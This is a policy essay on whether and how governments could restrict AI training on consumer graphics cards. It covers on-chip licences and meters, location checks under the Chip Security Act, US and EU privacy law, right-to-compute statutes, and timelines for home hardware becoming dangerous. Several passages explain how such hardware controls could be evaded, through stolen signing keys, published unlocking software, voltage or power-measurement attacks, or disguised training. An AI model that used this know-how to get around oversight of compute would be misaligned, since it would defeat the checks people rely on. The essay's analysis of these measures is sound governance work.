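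Making AI training impossible on a consumer chip would require the chip to recognise training and stop it. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy on a research computing system, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. If the errors were spread evenly, the chip would wrongly block one in 20 ordinary jobs, which is far too many for a product people buy to play games.

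### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find new cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid card owners for doing calculations. In February Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company wanted to leave more cards for gamers and sell miners a separate line of mining processors. In May it extended the limiter to new versions of three faster cards.

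Miners had completely defeated the limiter by May 2022. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had much purpose.

This is a discouraging precedent, because mining should have been easier to block than training. Ethereum miners all ran nearly the same fixed, public calculation, whereas AI models vary in size and design. The limiter also had to stop only ordinary customers, because armies and intelligence agencies had no need to mine Ethereum on gaming cards.

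Chip controls on AI training may work better than Nvidia's mining limiter did. Every miner with a limited card could earn more by removing the limit, so many people wanted a way around it, while few gamers would want to train an illegal model. Nvidia's limiter also had no legal backing, whereas a government could prosecute people who sold unlocked cards or unlocking software. A limit that holds for 15 months might be worthwhile if the aim is a short delay, but the treaty drafters want their limits to last much longer.

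### How close the technology is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates each control on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. The ratings mainly cover AI chips in data centres, where owners are easier to supervise. The controls most relevant to home computers are mostly towards the speculative end of the scale.

| Control | Rating | Main difficulty |
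|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against people who disguise training |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Give only a rough position |
| Meter on the chip | Needs research | Existing counters are for finding faults and do not resist tampering |
| Licence enforced by the chip, or an off-switch | Needs research | The owner has the chip and can attack it |
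| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative | Training methods need less and less data exchange |
| Approval by several parties before training | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

Supporters are often more optimistic. Anthony Aguirre writes in the "How to not build AGI" chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of such controls. He notes that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely and that IBM and Intel sell computers with functions they can unlock later. The two assessments are compatible. An H100 already counts its operations and checks its firmware, but its security features were designed to protect cloud customers from one another and do not cover physical attacks on the GPU.

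A more ambitious design would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each checking licences and disabling the circuits around it if its allowance ran out. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks instead of one. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, blocks this small are unlikely to have enough room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

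Controls on a chip in a home can tolerate some break-ins, as long as an attack on one card does not work on others. A skilled owner who spends a month breaking into one RTX 5090 unlocks only that card, and the treaty drafters are worried about much larger numbers. A flaw in the shared design is more dangerous, because one person could find it and publish software that unlocks every card of that model.

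The time needed to introduce the controls may be a bigger problem than tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme that started now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If regulators cut the limit of 16 H100s to a third of its previous level each year, new top gaming cards would reach it in about 2030, before the programme finished. People would also still own older cards without the controls.

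The participant who proposed signed code argued that society could develop secure chips that protect privacy before home computers became dangerous. This is reasonable if the danger is decades away, which depends on slowing research into better algorithms. Aguirre accepts that faster hardware would eventually bring even single GPUs under the controls, and that better algorithms might make limits on computation irrelevant.

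### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on where chips are. To check a location, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a private key of its own. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A reply that arrives within that time must therefore come from a chip no more than 150 kilometres away:

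greatest distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Using several servers can narrow down the position further, but the estimate is usually rough because internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* suggests that the method is unlikely to show much more than the country. That is enough to detect an H100 that should be in Malaysia but is in China. It would be almost useless for licensing home computers, because it cannot distinguish one house from the next.

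The Chip Security Act would require such checks, or an alternative, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman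 (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a year is too long and that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this or put it in writing.

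Nvidia's own products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that shows data-centre operators where their GPUs are and how well they are working. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install it themselves, that it was voluntary at first, and that it cannot turn a chip off. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia can enforce this because those companies want more chips from it. A gamer who has already bought a card has much less reason to install tracking software.

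Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to propose a law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This is the closest proposal in American politics to the digital licence that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Foster has not published the text, so it is unclear whether "advanced" would include a gaming card such as the RTX 5090.

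### Security holes and who holds the keys

Nvidia publicly opposes any control that could turn its chips off. In an August 2025 blog post, it said that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). A week earlier, the Chinese government had summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but kill switches would also create a real security risk.

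A licence avoids part of that risk because the chip stops when its allowance runs out, so nobody needs the power to send a shutdown command. Hackers who wanted to disable millions of cards would have to keep owners from getting new licences, for instance by attacking the issuer's servers. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover from an attack, but would also let an offender carry on for longer. For example, a one-month licence would be too long to stop an illegal run that a card can complete in two weeks.

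Someone who stole the private key could write valid licences for any card, and the limit would stop working without honest owners noticing. The issuer could switch to a new key, but cards already sold would still accept licences signed with the old one if the manufacturer had stored the matching public key in unalterable memory. Updatable memory would solve this, but attackers could try to change it too. Some researchers recommend publishing the design of the security circuits, which would let outsiders look for flaws and hidden functions but would not protect against the use of a stolen key.

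Whoever holds the key could also refuse licences for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety. Aguirre's answer is to divide the power, so that a licence needs signatures from several governments or other bodies. The number of signatures determines who can stop a card from working:

number of refusals that block a licence = number of key holders − signatures required + 1

If a licence needed signatures from all five key holders, any one of them could disable everyone's cards by refusing to sign. If it needed only three, blocking it would take three refusals, but any three key holders could approve a dangerous training run over the objections of the other two. Requiring more signatures makes dangerous training harder to approve, but it also makes it easier for a government to switch off another country's computers.

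## Law, liberty and the concentration of power

American and European courts would probably accept a register of fast graphics cards, but they would be much less likely to accept a monitor that reported what every card was doing. Neither has a direct precedent, so the best guide is past rulings on houses, phones and published software.

### Searches of homes and computers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". To search a home, police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A private company that collects information because the law requires it can count as acting for the government, so officials could not avoid the rule by leaving the monitoring to a chipmaker such as Nvidia.

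In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at an Oregon house from a car in the street. The camera showed that part of the house was unusually warm, which suggested that someone was growing marijuana under strong lamps. Although the agents had not gone inside, they had learned about the inside of a home with a device that the public did not generally use. Agents who used a thermal camera to look for the heat of 76 graphics cards in a home would face much the same legal problem.

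In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled on smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, where the city-owned utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that the answer might change if police could easily get the readings. A programme that used them to look for illegal AI training would be much harder to defend.

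The Court has been especially protective of digital devices. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, though they can search the person's pockets without one. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a robbery suspect whose phone companies had given the FBI 127 days of location records. Under older cases, the government could obtain bank and telephone records without a warrant because customers had shared the information with a company. The Court decided 5–4 that location records were too revealing for that rule, and that obtaining seven days of them was a search.

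A register of card owners resembles the older cases more than it does *Carpenter*. The shop already knows who bought the card, and one purchase says little about the buyer's life. Visiting owners to check the register would be legally more difficult. Under *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), housing inspectors need a warrant if an occupant refuses entry, but a judge can approve inspections of a whole area without evidence against any one household. The government might therefore be able to check a random sample of homes. It could also try to make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, although courts limit its power to require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit.

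A continuous monitor would be in the home, examine a computer and build up a record over months, so *Kyllo*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* would all count against it. The government's best argument is that courts sometimes allow searches without suspicion, such as checkpoints for drunk drivers, when their purpose goes beyond ordinary policing. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints for finding drugs but said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A judge who believed somebody was about to finish training a catastrophic AI might allow similar searches for a few days, but permanent monitoring of millions of homes would be much harder to justify.

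The government might also design the monitor to report only illegal training. The Court has held that using a drug-sniffing dog at a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because the dog reveals only something that nobody has a right to possess. But a monitor that makes mistakes would also reveal legal activity. And in 2013 the Court treated bringing a dog to a house's front porch as a search. A chip that stopped the training without reporting it would probably avoid the Fourth Amendment, since officials would learn nothing.

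### Code as speech

Several American courts have applied the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to computer code. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, including its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials told him to get a licence first, and he sued in 1995.

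A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein 2–1 in May 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no final deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The ruling is famous but a weak precedent, because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. But in 2000 another federal appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

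Courts also accept that code does things as well as expressing ideas. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but let the government regulate what it did, under a less demanding test.

A register would probably survive a First Amendment challenge unless officials used it against particular speakers, as Romania did with its typewriters. A licence is riskier because people use graphics cards to make films, games and scientific models. An official who could refuse a card because of what the applicant planned to make would have the kind of discretion that the *Bernstein* court condemned. Neutral criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal would reduce that risk.

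Requiring approval for every program before a card could run it would be even more vulnerable to legal challenge, because programmers would need official permission to run their own work. A ban on training above a fixed number of operations is probably easier to defend, because it applies regardless of the model's subject. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is a form of speech.

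A tax on consumer chips, which Scott Alexander suggests as a worst case under Plan A, would probably be lawful if everyone paid it. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, but that tax fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers.

### European limits on general surveillance

Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights only if it is necessary and proportionate and leaves their essence intact. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law.

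The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules many times to data retention, which requires phone and internet companies to keep records about all their customers in case the police need them. A 2006 directive required companies to store, for six months to two years, details of who contacted whom, when and from where. The court struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), largely because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime. The court applied the same reasoning to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016).

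The court allowed some exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A government may order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and if an independent body can review the order. Governments may also require companies to keep basic information about customers' identities, which the court considers much less revealing than a record of their communications.

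This distinction favours a simple register. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, voted six to one to uphold a law that made buyers of prepaid SIM cards give their name, address and date of birth. A register of graphics cards would need little more than those details and a serial number, but the office would have to limit who could use the data and delete records it no longer needed. For a licence, the government would also have to show that registration was not enough, and applicants would need a way to challenge a refusal in court.

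A monitor in every home would be closer to the data retention that the court rejected. Even if each monitor reported only a yearly total, the system would collect data about millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. The national security exception might cover this monitoring during an emergency, but a limit on AI training might have to last for decades.

Inspecting people's programs and files would be harder to justify under EU law. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU Court of Justice said that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so no benefit can justify it. Files on a home computer are not always communications, but judges would probably protect them just as strongly.

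In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The state may secretly break into a computer only if there is evidence of a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as human life or the foundations of human existence, and normally only with a judge's order. German police might therefore get permission to search a suspect's PC for a catastrophic AI, but the ruling does not support searching everyone's.

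### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to protect computer owners with new laws. Under Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts normally apply to a law.

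The act defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and almost anything else that processes information. It also lists permits among the government actions it covers, so it would apply to a state licence for graphics cards. It is less clear whether it would apply to a register, because recording an owner's name does not necessarily restrict what the owner can do.

The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

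- making AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power station, have a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise

The list does not include preventing a catastrophe, but it is open-ended, and the act's preamble mentions public health and safety. Montana could probably persuade a court that the aim was compelling, but it would have more trouble showing that less restrictive measures, such as controls on data centres, would not work. The words "lawful purposes" also leave a gap, since the state could try to outlaw a type of training first and then argue that the act did not protect it.

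Montana's act would not stop a national licence, because it covers only state and local government and states that it does not override federal law. Montana could still refuse to help run the licensing system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local police carry out background checks on gun buyers. Although the act describes the right as part of the state constitution's existing protection of property and free expression, it is an ordinary law that the legislature could repeal.

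The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Other states have been slower to follow, but Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reported right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia by May 2026. The bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers. ALEC warns that broad licensing could keep new companies out of the market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

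New Hampshire came fairly close to passing a right-to-compute law. Its House passed a bill in March 2026 after a unanimous committee vote, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket in New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law. Lawmakers there had also proposed a constitutional amendment, according to Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). An amendment would protect owners better than Montana's act does, because a later legislature could not simply repeal it.

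Ohio's bill left committee on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not voted on it by August. Lawmakers have until mid-December to pass bills this session. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* expressly protects possession of a computer and restricts permit requirements. But it binds only state agencies and local governments. The legislature could still pass a licensing law and tell an agency to enforce it.

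Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that limit what local governments can do, told Route Fifty that nobody has an absolute right to compute. Zellers compared limits on AI with bans on indoor smoking, which protect other people. This is a good objection to an absolute right, but Montana's act allows restrictions. The act mainly shifts the burden of proof to the government, which seems reasonable for a licence on home computers.

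### Whether effective rules must reach personal computers

Togelius (2023), a computer scientist who works on AI and games, argued in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that freedom of speech should include freedom to compute. Nuclear weapons, he argued, are relatively easy to control because they need rare materials, specialised machines and thousands of workers, whereas AI needs mathematics that any computer can do. The methods also keep changing, so if a government restricts one, researchers will find another that does the same job, perhaps by spreading the work over many small machines. An effective rule would therefore have to cover whatever people compute on their own devices, and Togelius was worried about the surveillance this would require.

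Some of Togelius's argument applies less to a compute threshold than to the rules he had in mind, which would restrict models with more than a certain number of parameters. A developer can avoid a parameter limit by using several small models instead of one large one, but a limit on total operations covers both. Togelius also moves quickly from what a computer can do in principle to what it can do in a reasonable time. A gaming card can train an AI model, but it would need 377 years to reach the threshold above which the treaty drafts ban all training.

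In July 2026, Scott Alexander defended Plan A against similar complaints on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that its rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation and do not require household licences. He guesses that the chip industry, now about the middle of American industries for annoying regulation, would move to the 95th percentile, and that chip prices would rise by perhaps a few per cent.

Alexander separates the burden a rule imposes directly from the harm caused by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine stops people from buying cocaine, but it has also led to police raids and drug cartels. Alexander expects few such side effects from chip rules because there are only a few factories and large companies to inspect. This is convincing for data centres, but the same reasoning suggests that rules for millions of gaming cards could go badly, because police would have to enforce them against individuals,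 who could hide their cards or buy them illegally.

Togelius and Alexander are largely discussing different limits over different periods. Togelius means a rule that would stop anyone from gaining a dangerous ability by any method, however far the technology advanced. Alexander means a limit on the most powerful AI until about 2040, while one training run still needs a large share of the world's home computers. Both can be right, but Alexander's answer would fail if home machines became dangerous before 2040, and Togelius's conclusion does not follow while those machines remain too slow to be dangerous.

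Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Togelius sees no credible threat to humanity from AI, so in his view almost any loss of freedom would be unjustified. Someone who takes the threat seriously could accept all of his technical points and still want the rules.

### Control of compute as political power

The former export-control adviser who looked for a way to stop only dangerous uses of AI chips also argues against strict controls on political grounds. Whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have enormous power, and might use it to set up an authoritarian government that nobody could ever remove. The adviser thinks this is more likely while democracies are already weakening, and that it could cause so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. In the adviser's view, people overlook this danger when they describe strict controls as delaying AI's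 benefits in return for a much lower risk of extinction.

The adviser accepts that AI itself could be catastrophic and does not oppose all controls. The argument is about how much control governments should have, and it applies most strongly to a system that can switch off computers or monitor what they do. A register gives a government far less power, though a future dictator could use it to find the owners of cards to confiscate.

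Plan A's defenders reply that power would also become concentrated without the plan. One company might build superintelligence first and take over most of the economy, or its government might take over the company. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing the leading companies and making every AI company publish its research methods. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

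Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would keep only half of that bargain, adopting the plan's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the duty to publish methods. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, another critic argued more generally that the governments carrying out any plan to share power could agree on a version that keeps the power for themselves.

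Plan A would let governments physically monitor the computers that run AI, while some services would promise users privacy by not storing what they write. A critic noted that only 100,000 H100-equivalents would give users full protection of this kind, another 100 million would give partial protection, and up to 100 billion would give none. If all three groups reached their limits, about 99.9% of the computing power would have no such protection. The critic also found nothing in the plan that would make a government keep the promise.

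One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about them. The author added that the plan could still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private computing. Those changes would answer much of the objection.

Home computers let people use AI without a company or government seeing what they ask, so exempting them from licensing or registration protects political freedom as well as gaming. But the exemption would gradually become less valuable if nobody could publish new models to run on them. Publishing research methods spreads power among companies and countries, but it could also help hobbyists train dangerous models at home sooner.

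### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a society should do if destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, somebody would eventually use one.

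A home computer that could train a catastrophic AI would be a black ball of this kind. Bostrom suggests four possible responses: restrict the technology, make sure few people want to misuse it, police people before they act, or create effective global government. The first two would probably not be enough alone if the technology was already cheap and widespread. Bostrom therefore describes an extreme form of policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags.

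Bostrom argues that if such a technology exists and nothing milder can contain it, pervasive surveillance may be the only way to survive. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that surveillance could help a dictatorship to last. A monitor for AI training would be far less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck, but the case for it would depend on the same conditions.

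Bostrom and the former adviser mostly disagree about which risk deserves more attention, and small changes in the estimates can determine whether strict controls are justified. Suppose that strict controls cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 6%. If both outcomes are equally bad and cannot happen together, the total risk falls from 11% to 10%. If the chance of dictatorship rises to 8% instead, the controls do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within two percentage points, which is a strong reason to try measures that give governments less power.

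### Slowing research to avoid the choice

Governments might avoid choosing between surveillance and catastrophe by keeping home computers from becoming dangerous. This idea was the main subject of the 2026 online debate in which one participant proposed signed code. The debate began with the claim that it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop. Present methods are so inefficient that banning AI data centres or powerful GPUs could delay superintelligence by years or decades, but preventing it for centuries would eventually require much more invasive controls.

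The participant who proposed signed code replied that the choice was at least a century away, because society could stop making faster chips and better algorithms. Another thought that 10 to 15 years was more realistic for training models better than today's on something much smaller than a data centre. A calculation shows what each estimate requires. An RTX 5090 running at 30% of its speed for a year does about 2 × 10^21 operations, and a frontier run takes about 5 × 10^26, or 250,000 times as many. If home hardware improves by a factor g each year and algorithms by a factor a:

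years until one card can do the run in a year = ln(250,000) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

| Algorithmic progress | Home hardware | One card | 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold each year | Improves 35% a year | 9 years | 6 years |
| Half that speed (a = 1.7) | Improves 35% a year | 15 years | 9 years |
| Half that speed (a = 1.7) | No improvement | 23 years | 14 years |
| A tenth of that speed (a = 1.12) | Improves 35% a year | 30 years | 19 years |
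| A tenth of that speed (a = 1.12) | No improvement | 113 years | 71 years |

The table does not account for the cards' small memory or the losses from linking them, so the real times would be longer. It is also based on the compute used for today's frontier models, and superintelligence might need much more. If superintelligence needed a thousand times more, the 9 years in the first row would become 14.

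A century is therefore possible, but only if hardware stops improving and algorithms almost stop improving. Limits on data centres alone might achieve something closer to the middle rows. The participant who proposed signed code guessed, in another discussion, that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. A forecaster who modelled this also found that progress would slow by roughly half if compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, but by less if it stopped in 2029. If recent trends continue, a single home graphics card could match today's frontier training runs by about 2035, within the period Plan A covers.

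A sudden discovery could shorten all these times. A method that needed a hundredth of the compute would have the same effect as having 100 cards, so the last column also covers that case. The participant who expected a century agreed that such a discovery was the main uncertainty, and that giving up substantial civil liberties might be worthwhile as insurance, but wanted to take the basic precautions first.

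Some participants hoped that if universities, funders and colleagues treated research towards superintelligence as shameful, few people would do it and a government would need less force to prevent it. Others doubted this because many well-meaning people believe that superintelligence would be wonderful, whereas hardly anyone believes that about starting a pandemic.

They also disagreed about whether nuclear controls were a good model. One participant described laser enrichment, a possible way to make uranium suitable for bombs. Scientists have studied the basic physics since the 1970s and publish it openly, although a cheap method would make bombs much harder to control. Authorities intervene only when somebody tries to build a working system. The participant who favoured slowing research wanted a similar boundary in computer science. Researchers could do related work freely, but the authorities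 would visit anyone who published a way to double training efficiency.

A critic replied that this would restrict much more speech than nuclear rules do, because many people would work on AI algorithms independently if companies and universities had to stop, while few want to design better bombs in their spare time. The advocate was about 85% confident that independent researchers would not get far without industrial investment, so the government could leave most of them alone. The risk is that a small group could find a large improvement and publish it.

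American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing algorithms as a prior restraint, as in *Bernstein*. In the nearest nuclear precedent, a judge in 1979 temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same practical difficulty, because one copy of a paper can spread a method.

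Governments could slow some research without censoring it, either by refusing to fund it or by limiting the compute available for large experiments. These measures would leave people free to discuss and publish their ideas, but would not stop someone from testing a new algorithm on a gaming PC.
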